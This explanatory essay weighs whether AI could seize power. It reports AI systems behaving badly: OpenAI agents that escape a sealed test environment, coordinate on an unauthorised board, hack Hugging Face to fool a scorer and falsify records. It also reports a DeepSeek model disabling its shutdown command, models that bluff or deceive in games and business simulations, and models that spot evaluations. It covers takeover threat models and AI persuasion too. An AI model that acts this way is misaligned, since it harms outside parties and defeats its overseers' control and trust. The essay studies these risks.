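Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People today are far more powerful than ancestors with much the same brains, because they have better tools and institutions. A capable AI gains power only through access to things such as bank accounts, laboratories or weapons, so people can limit its power without making it less capable. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread slowly in high-stakes fields, where organisations and regulators can lag decades behind the technology.

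They clarified this position in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025). They write that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, rather than when developers create it. Many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. They also think people can keep AI under control without first solving the problem of giving it the right goals, and that such control does not seem particularly hard to achieve. They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, the loop behind an intelligence explosion.

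Their more recent work is about the difference between AI's abilities and the results it produces. In February 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor published a paper on the gap between what AI agents can do and how reliably they do it. The same month, Kapoor and Justin Curl argued that AI would not automatically make legal services cheaper. The guide had already suggested that competition between lawyers could prevent savings. If AI lets both sides produce twice as many arguments, both may spend more effort without either gaining an advantage.

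Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that humans did not evolve to forecast accurately, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends more on tools and training than on biology, and that well-trained teams can already forecast almost as accurately as the available data allow.

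The critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls it "deeply wrong" to see AI as just a new tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but disputes that this justifies treating AI like earlier technologies. External limits also work only while people keep them in place, and giving AI agents more access can be very profitable. A government in an arms race could also exempt its military from the rules that slow AI down in hospitals. The claim that risks arise on deployment looks weaker after the summer of 2026, when agents working inside OpenAI broke into another company. Internal use could be counted as deployment, but outside regulators and customers have few opportunities to step in before it causes harm.

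In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel thinks rulers are powerful because many people accept their authority and cooperate with them, which has little to do with the skills that AI companies currently train. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire.

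Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, with Bob, an average American who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's power comes from knowledge and institutions that countless other people built. An AI as intelligent as a single human would therefore gain little power from its intelligence alone. Even a mind somewhat better than the best scientist's would not match what large organisations do. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

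Several of Grace's examples suggest that intelligence does not reliably defeat other advantages. Elephants do not rule gnats, and people with an IQ of 130 earn only roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Grace also notes that about 2,000 Elo points separate the best chess players from the worst, which counts against the objection that humans differ too little in intelligence for such comparisons to mean much. Companies pursue goals, seek power and can do things no individual could, she observes, yet they have not taken over the world. Unlike companies, however, an AI system might not depend on human employees who can refuse to take part.

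Grace's argument applies most strongly to AI that is only slightly smarter than people. She expects AI systems to be better than humans at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating, but they would lack legal rights and their wages would go to their owners. Whether they could take over then depends largely on how much thinking they do, in total, towards their own ends. They probably could not if that thinking amounted to slightly more than one von Neumann's, but they probably could if it matched that of a million present-day civilisations.

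### Strength in numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent. Training an advanced model takes far more computation than running one. He estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year.

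If training takes 10^30 calculations and one copy, working at human speed, needs 10^14 calculations per second, the computation used in training could run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 317 million years), or 317 million copies for one year. If each copy needed ten times as much computation, there would still be enough to run about 32 million for a year. Developers could also run fewer copies at higher speed, as far as the hardware allowed.

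Much of what Grace says about individual geniuses doesn't apply to Karnofsky's AIs, because they would form a society of their own. They could divide up work, share discoveries immediately, earn money online and recruit human helpers. In time, they could acquire a site where people could not easily switch them off. They could win through numbers and organisation, as human armies and companies already do, without any single plan being beyond human understanding. Vingean unpredictability, the difficulty of predicting exactly what a smarter mind will do, would add to their advantage.

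The copies would still have to agree to act against people. Identical copies might share the same aims, but each would be doing a job for someone, and Grace suggests that most of their work would go to those jobs while AI is still a small part of the world's thinking. The break-in by OpenAI's agents showed that hundreds of copies can join in something their owner did not want, although people had set the task. Barak and Edelman's argument implies that people would also have copies working for them, but this helps only if those copies would report a plot instead of joining it. The computers would start out in buildings that people own, guard and power, so the AIs would need to avoid alarming anyone until they had another base.

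### Cortés and Pizarro

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who worked with Alexander on the scenario *AI 2027*, looked for historical evidence that a small advantage can be enough. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), he argued that small European forces took over large regions with only modest advantages in technology and experience. His best-known cases are the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires.

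Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. Within months he had entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, and taken the emperor Moctezuma hostage. Smallpox had not yet reached the city, so it does not explain this first success. But in the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out and killed several hundred of them. Smallpox arrived that autumn and killed many of the city's people, including Moctezuma's successor. When Cortés besieged Tenochtitlan in 1521, he had about 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, many of them from Tlaxcala, a long-standing enemy of the Aztecs.

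Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men, while Atahualpa's army of tens of thousands was camped nearby. The Incas had just fought a civil war over the succession, after an epidemic probably killed the previous emperor. Pizarro knew how Cortés had seized Moctezuma, but Atahualpa had no news of Mexico. Peoples who resented Inca rule then joined the Spaniards. In 1536 a large Inca army besieged the Spaniards in Cusco and failed to dislodge them, but an independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572.

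These conquests are evidence against Hoel's claim that numbers and territory decide such contests. A few hundred people turned much larger societies against themselves, and nothing suggests they were more intelligent than their opponents. Their success fits Patel's view that power comes from getting others to cooperate. It also fits Karnofsky's view, since an AI might likewise find human factions willing to use it against their rivals.

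The sceptics can point to the steel weapons, horses and ships the Spaniards brought, and to reinforcements from Spain's colonies. An AI acting alone would have none of these at first, and no natural epidemic would weaken its opponents, though the AI might try to create one. Famous conquests also make such ventures seem to succeed more often than they do. Maya warriors drove off the Spanish expedition of 1517 and fatally wounded its leader, and the last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697.

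Modern governments are better informed than Atahualpa was. They can follow events on the other side of the world within minutes, and they have had years of public warnings about AI. But those warnings may not help much if each government fears its rivals more than it fears the AI. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to ally with Cortés, and the alliance destroyed their enemy, the Aztec Empire. They kept some privileges afterwards, but they lived under Spanish rule for the next three centuries.

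## How good are today's systems at strategy?

Chess matches and Spanish conquests are only indirect evidence about AI. Researchers can also test existing systems, and in 2026 they gained real incidents to study. The early tests were closed games, where the legal moves are known and everyone can tell who has won. Later tests are more like diplomacy, business and war. A good result is evidence of strategic ability in the wider world only to the extent that the test resembles it.

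### Go and Diplomacy

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game it placed a stone where professionals would not normally play, and some commentators thought it had blundered. AlphaGo put the chance that a human would play the move at about 1 in 10,000. It won that game and went on to win the match 4–1. Experts had not predicted the move but could appreciate it afterwards, which is how Vingean unpredictability usually looks in a closed game. Lee won the fourth game after playing a move that AlphaGo had rated about equally improbable.

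Later Go programs became even stronger, but they had a strange weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. The attacker practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check how the copy would respond in any position. Its training used less than 14% as much computing power as KataGo's. It then won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at a setting well above the level of the best humans. It won by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which the attacker then surrounded and captured. Giving KataGo more thinking time helped, but the attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move.

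Human experts can learn the trick and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. The attacking program itself loses to most amateurs, so no set of Elo ratings can fit these results. Its 97% score against KataGo corresponds to a rating lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.97/0.03), or about 600 points, and a player that far above KataGo should easily beat every human. A long record of wins against ordinary opponents therefore does not guarantee success against someone who has looked specifically for the winner's weak points.

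KataGo's developer responded by adding games of this kind to the program's training, which reduced the weakness but did not eliminate it. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that newly trained attackers still won 65% of games against one updated version, and 56% against a later version that searched much more deeply.

A similar weakness in a hostile AI would be harder to find. The attackers were able to play as many practice games as they liked against a frozen copy that never learned from its defeats. Governments might get such a copy from the AI's developer, but a real conflict allows few rehearsals, and the opponent may change its strategy after one loss. This kind of weakness is more relevant to state domination, because a country that relied on AI to run its forces would have to worry that a rival had stolen a copy and was searching it for flaws.

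Unlike Go, Diplomacy, a board game about Europe before the First World War, consists mostly of bargaining. Seven players negotiate in private, write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same moment, and nothing binds them to their promises. In 2022 Cicero, a program from Meta, played 40 games online against people. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. Meta had tried to make Cicero honest, but in one game, playing France, it plotted with Germany against England while promising England protection.

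Cicero combined a language model with a planning program that Meta had built specifically for the board game Diplomacy. The game has a fixed map, a short list of legal orders and a goal that every player knows. Real diplomats have no such list and often disagree about what would count as winning. Persuading six opponents in a board game is also weak evidence that an AI could persuade whole populations.

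### Simulated nuclear crises

General-purpose language models can role-play any crisis that researchers describe in words. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. Such studies mostly tested one-off decisions, so they could not show how a model builds or exploits a reputation.

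In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had three models play longer crises against each other. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all of which now have stronger successors. Each model led one of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Every pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

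On each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next action. It then announced an intended action and chose its actual one from 30 options, which ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides chose at the same time, and the action did not have to match the announcement, so Payne could measure how often the models bluffed.

The models' actions matched their announcements about 70% of the time, with Claude and GPT-5.2 at 72–75% and Gemini at 50%. Claude's record depended heavily on the stakes. On the lower rungs of the ladder it did what it had announced 84% of the time, but it went further than announced in 70% of its actions in the middle range and 60% near the top. Its opponents could see this in their record of past turns but still failed to adjust. A mismatch is not always a lie, but in some of their private notes the models wrote openly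 about exploiting an opponent's mistaken beliefs.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 76%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 made an extreme choice that a random accident built into the simulation escalated to all-out war. Nuclear threats seldom worked, and opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model chose any of them.

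GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight games with a deadline. If deadlines made no difference, its six defeats would include all four open-ended games only about 3% of the time. But the deadline scenarios also had different storylines, including threats to a regime's survival, so Payne could not fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's. In one deadline game, GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack on the nineteenth. Gemini had just predicted a conventional offensive, citing GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it announced.

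According to Rendall and colleagues, Payne argued in 2018 that AI's reliance on pattern recognition made it ill-suited to tasks requiring empathy and an understanding of context. The models in his tournament often read their opponents better than that would suggest, and Claude predicted actions in the open-ended games fairly accurately. But the models' worst errors fit his argument, because they expected an opponent to behave as it had before when the situation gave it every reason to behave differently.

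The rules of the game explain much of the escalation. On each turn, the side that takes the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead ends the game. A player who holds back therefore tends to lose territory. The game ends in mutual destruction only if both sides choose all-out war on the same turn. Payne's instructions also described one of the leaders as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and warned some players that their opportunity might not come again. A model that escalated under these conditions may simply have been playing well.

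The findings on deception depend less on the scoring, because the rules never required a player to announce one thing and do another. But the rules did invite deception by asking for the announcement and the action separately. The study had no human players, so it cannot show whether the models are better strategists than people. The models also did not have to keep an army supplied or a cabinet united, and no game lasted longer than 40 turns.

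### Forecasting

A strategist needs to judge what is likely to happen next, and forecasting tournaments can test this with questions about real events. Nobody knows the answers when forecasts are due, so a model cannot have memorised them. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, projected in February that AI systems could overtake its general community of forecasters by April and its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

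On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth in a field of hundreds. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The questions covered things such as the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Most points went to the forecasts that stayed closest to the truth for longest, which favours a program that can update its answers day and night, and the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

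A separate Metaculus contest compares the ten best bots, as a team, with ten professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals finished ahead by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times out of ten. The professionals' lead had been 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024, 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot.

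In July the Forecasting Research Institute also found that AI matched skilled human forecasters on the institute's own set of questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose writer works with the AI forecasting firm Preseen, attributes the improvement largely to thoroughness. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. The article says an AI can do research in half an hour that would take the writer a week. But it compares the recent tournament wins to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head contests.

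These results do not yet settle whether trained forecasters are already close to the limit, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue and Scott Alexander disputes. If they are, the bots' scores should level off near the professionals'. A clear lead for the bots over the next few seasons would support Alexander's view.

The Metaculus Cup covers about four months, whereas a plan to gain lasting power could take years. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI firm Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an edge in forecasting that far ahead, although capable AI forecasters have not existed long enough to test this properly. Barak and Edelman would expect the difference between good and mediocre forecasters to shrink over such long periods anyway.

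Forecasters also don't have to change the events they predict, and something like the oil price isn't an opponent that can deliberately mislead them. Prediction markets are a little closer to strategy because other traders react and accuracy earns money. The AI firm FutureSearch gained 6% on a $100,000 portfolio between June and September. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, but this was the sixth-best return in the market's history, according to Hindustan Times, so it is weak evidence of what a typical AI trader could earn.

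### Running a business

Running a business takes a long series of connected decisions, so a careless order one month can cause a cash shortage the next. In early 2025 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gave language models a simulated vending-machine business with $500 in cash. The models had to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its results varied widely, and in one run it wrongly concluded that the business had closed and tried to report the continued daily charges to the FBI.

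A real shop was harder to run. In 2025 a Claude model managed a small one in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month and lost money. Employees talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them.

Models soon became steadier. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 over a simulated year. Andon Labs had told it to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. It misled suppliers, promised a customer a refund it never paid, and fixed prices with the AIs running competing machines.

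These scores are further evidence against Barak and Edelman's doubts about training AI for long-term goals. But selling drinks repeats the same short cycle many times. A manager who sets the price too high sees sales fall within days and can correct it. The tests measure whether a model can stay on task for a long time, which a takeover would also require, but not whether it can judge a plan that would take years to succeed while opponents tried to ruin it.

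### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had ordered an attack. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with some of its usual safeguards switched off, and the agents got out of a test environment it had meant to seal off from the internet. In its technical report, OpenAI calls their actions unintended and describes them as a by-product of trying to solve the tests.

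OpenAI had intended about 1,200 agents to work separately, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate and hack* (Shivam) reports that around 700 of them took part in the activity against Hugging Face. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July.

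The agents' original goal was to get a good score. A security expert quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* blames the attack on roughly 200 impossible test tasks. Many agents concluded that they could not succeed honestly and began looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer, and the attack became part of that effort. The only customer content they accessed at Hugging Face was a set of solutions to the tests.

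Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and made its role public on 21 July. It could have acted much earlier. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that models under test had reached the internet by 26 May and that an internal team had noticed. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) says the company missed several such signs and failed to act on them.

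These warnings make the attack a weaker example of Vingean unpredictability than move 37. Experts watching AlphaGo closely did not foresee its move, whereas OpenAI had evidence of similar behaviour more than six weeks before the attack. OpenAI also believes the monitoring it uses for its commercial products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. To prevent the attack, staff needed to take the earlier escapes seriously, but they did not need to predict exactly what the agents would do.

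The coordination was more novel. One agent set up the main message board, and more than 50 others found it within hours. They shared tools and divided large problems into smaller ones. One especially busy agent issued hundreds of assignments, about 10% of the total during the periods when it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on. In a sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that traced back to it. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes an agent that wrote "We should obey collective" and, after some delay, apparently agreed to an experiment that would make it fail its own task.

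The attack fits Karnofsky's picture of AIs that are dangerous because they are numerous and organised. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 hostile actions, or roughly 25 for each agent that took part. But the agents had unusually good reasons to cooperate. They faced similar tests, and OpenAI had trained the research model, which carried out most of the attack, to persist and collaborate with other agents. Copies working for rival companies or governments would have conflicting instructions, and the attack does not show that they would unite.

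The agents adapted quickly when blocked. OpenAI shut down their first means of communication in early July, and they had another by 8 July. Shivam writes in *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* that investigators found thousands of small decisions rather than one scripted attack, and that the agents set up a base on computers outside OpenAI. They tried a route, saw whether it worked and chose the next step accordingly.

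Such an attack requires little long-range planning. The main campaign lasted days, and its purpose was to do well on a test already under way. An AI that wanted lasting power might have to hide its aims for months or years, gather resources and avoid alarming anyone before it was ready. Some of the agents found ways to falsify or delete records of their actions, a skill that would help in a longer plot. But they left enough evidence for investigators to reconstruct much of what had happened.

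That reconstruction also has limits. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a contractor from Redwood Research wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that they spent six days on site at OpenAI. They could not have read all the records themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They did not notice it lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have caught it if it had. Their account of who sent what to whom is easier to check than their explanation of why it was sent.

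Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the incidents of six months earlier. This personal judgement depends on how difficult the remaining steps are. She may be right if long-term concealment and control of physical resources are only slightly harder than hacking, but if they are the main obstacle, agents could become much better hackers and still be far from a takeover.

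### Chinese models

Most of the known incidents involve American companies. OpenAI has also admitted that its agents hacked into other websites, including an Australian government data portal. AFP's *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) reports growing evidence of worrying behaviour by Chinese models, though on a smaller scale and with less detail. In October 2026 a security team with roots in California reported a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent seeking information from a map app. Tencent acknowledged some unintended web browsing but said it had found no deliberate targeting or coordination. It added that the activity came from evaluations of other companies' models.

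American security companies have said that Kimi models, made by the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, got online when they should not have. The Chinese testing company Fangcun AI found that a new lightweight DeepSeek model was clearly safer than its predecessors. In some tests, however, when the model learned that a shutdown was coming and had no clear instructions on how to respond, it disabled the shutdown command so that it could keep working. This looks like the resistance to shutdown that Bostrom predicted, but it does not show that the model had any aim beyond its task.

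The small number of reports from China does not mean that Chinese models are safer. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP that Chinese laboratories are afraid to reveal anything that might hurt their reputation, and the country has few independent testers. Fangcun's chief executive, Xiaojian Li, warns that advanced AI can tell when someone is evaluating it and change its answers. A government would therefore find it hard to know in advance whether AI agents it used against its rivals would follow orders.

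## Can AI manipulate people at scale?

Geoffrey Hinton expects that AI will be able to cause chaos just by talking, without robots or an army. Whether he is right depends on how much talk can persuade people, which researchers have recently measured in experiments with tens of thousands of participants.

An AI could influence a population by argument, by deception or by controlling what people see. Suppose a town is about to vote on a bypass. A campaigner who publishes accurate traffic counts is persuading honestly, because voters can check the reason they are given and reject it. Inventing a fatal accident would be manipulation by deception. Filling the town's online forum with 200 imaginary residents would also be manipulation, because it would make opponents of the road feel outnumbered even if every fact in the posts were correct. Most experiments so far have tested argument, though the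 chatbots in them often got their facts wrong.

### Contests with expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with several groups of human persuaders in four experiments, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. They then discussed the proposal by text for a median of 14 minutes and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

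The researchers tried hard to give the humans a fair chance. They picked one group through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another group were elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. The professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The best performers in these groups could win £1,000.

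| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. In the first two experiments, no individual human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

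The AI won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims closely predicted how persuasive a group was. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants were hardly more likely to feel their partner had lied when more of the claims were false.

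So this is superhuman persuasion of a kind people can understand. The coaching tool showed the debaters what the AI would have written at any point in their own past conversations, but they still could not match it because they could not produce that much material in time. The rules also slowed them down by barring them from pasting in prepared text or typing while waiting for a reply, both of which a real campaigner could do.

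The fourth experiment measured behaviour as well as opinion. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Some first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, and others to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The sums were tiny and the researchers had supplied the money, so the result is weak evidence about whether an AI could persuade people to hand over their savings.

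The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments answered, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

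### The 2025 experiments

In an earlier and larger project, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested what makes a chatbot persuasive by having 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Giving the models personal information about participants, so that they could tailor messages to each individual as many people fear AI will, added less than one point to the effect. Training a model with ten times as much computation added about 1.6 points. Telling a model to use plenty of facts and evidence worked better than telling it to appeal to moral values or tell stories, and made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive.

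The researchers also made a small, freely available model much more persuasive. For each turn, the model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would change the participant's mind most. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time. A government or political group could therefore run a persuasive chatbot without the most advanced AI, and an AI company could not stop it by refusing service.

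Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. But when the researchers told a later version of GPT-4o to focus on information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Lying did not seem to explain its persuasiveness. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A model that has to make many claims seems to run out of good ones quickly. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained.

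In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found little benefit from tailoring messages, and no clear benefit from interaction. In the experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, by contrast, a conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message.

People's views about candidates are harder to change than their views about policies they have barely considered. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots on voters before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that the American conversations moved support for a candidate by two or three points out of 100, and that about a third of the shift remained a month later. Political advertising typically shifts vote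 choices by less than one point. The chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they promoted right-leaning candidates, even though the researchers had told them to stick to the facts.

The effects in Canada and Poland were larger. David Rand, a senior author, said that roughly one in ten respondents there switched their vote when asked how they would vote that day, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). That figure should be interpreted with some care. In Canada, people who talked to a chatbot favouring the Liberal leader Mark Carney were 8.4 percentage points more likely to choose him than people whose chatbot favoured his Conservative rival, but this gap combines the effects of two chatbots supporting opposing candidates. The pro-Carney chatbot raised his share by 5.0 points compared with participants' own answers before the conversation.

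### Why the effects shrink outside the laboratory

Researchers can pay people to talk to a chatbot about politics, but a campaign first has to get their attention. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (under 1%) wrote at least two messages.

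A study of persuasion by two Claude models estimated that a chatbot would cost $48–74 per vote gained, compared with $100 for video advertising. This assumed that the chatbot would work as well in real life as in the survey, but that a video would have only 1% of its survey effect. The 12 experts consulted for the study gave a median estimate of 14% for video. At that rate, advertising would cost only about $7 per vote, far less than the chatbot. Later models are more persuasive, but the same difficulty remains in getting people to talk to them.

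Vargiu and Nai point out that voters outside the laboratory see many contrasting messages and can ignore any of them. If both parties used equally good chatbots and reached similar numbers of voters, much of the effect would cancel out. An actor that could stop its rivals from reaching voters would have a much larger advantage than one that only had a better chatbot.

Distrust also offers some protection, though it is limited. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss with ChatGPT a belief about the economy that most economists reject. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their own political party. Those who read the strongest warning argued back more, and their beliefs changed 28% less than those of participants who received no warning. Knowing that the speaker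 is a machine seems to help even less. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference in persuasiveness between a chatbot that admitted to being an AI and one that claimed to be human.

### When a small shift matters

Suppose a million people vote in a contest between two candidates, A and B. B's campaign holds AI conversations with 20% of them, and 2% of those people switch from A to B and stay switched until election day. That is 200,000 conversations and 4,000 switched votes. Each switch takes a vote from A and gives one to B, so the margin moves by 8,000 votes. In general, if a campaign reaches a share r of voters and a net share s of them switch, the margin moves by 2rs as a share of all votes, which here is 2 × 0.20 × 0.02, or 0.8%.

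If the campaign switches 4,000 votes from candidate A to candidate B, it changes the result of an election that A would otherwise have won by 503,000 votes to 497,000. B now wins by 501,000 to 499,000. But if A would have won by 550,000 to 450,000, A still wins, by 546,000 to 454,000.

Reaching 20% of voters is a generous assumption. If the campaign relied on advertisements and got the same response as Chen and colleagues, it would hold about 8,800 conversations even if every voter saw the advertisement. About 180 votes would switch, which would matter only in an almost tied election. A state using this method against another country would do best to target elections that were already close.

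### What governments have tried

The fullest description of a Chinese AI propaganda system comes from 399 leaked pages about GoLaxy, a company founded in 2010 by a research institute of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University discovered the documents, and the New York Times reported on them in August 2025. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) describes a later analysis by the Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab. GoLaxy's core product is a "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro. According to Lawfare, it collects millions of pieces of data a day, builds psychological profiles and generates lasting online personas. Goldstein told The Record that GoLaxy tailored a persona to a single target, whereas older campaigns aimed at broad types such as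 single mothers in Michigan.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1169* records a report that GoLaxy tracked 180,000 Twitter accounts in 2020 to counter opposition to Hong Kong's national security law. GoLaxy also targeted Taiwan's 2024 election. The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025) reports that the Vanderbilt researchers found the company was also building profiles of thousands of Americans, and that GoLaxy denies affiliation with any government. Defense One (2025) found no public confirmation that Beijing directly controls the company, though the researchers say it has worked with senior intelligence, party and military bodies.

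These documents are much better evidence of what GoLaxy was trying to do than of what it achieved. Vanderbilt University (2025) writes only that the company "apparently deployed" its campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. GoLaxy watched the 180,000 accounts, which does not mean it influenced them, and nobody has published a measurement of how many people saw its messages or changed their minds. A company selling propaganda also has an incentive to exaggerate how well it works. GoLaxy tailored its personas, but tailoring added very little in the 2025 experiments. In Taiwan, the candidate Beijing most opposed, Lai Ching-te, won the presidency, although he might have won by more without interference.

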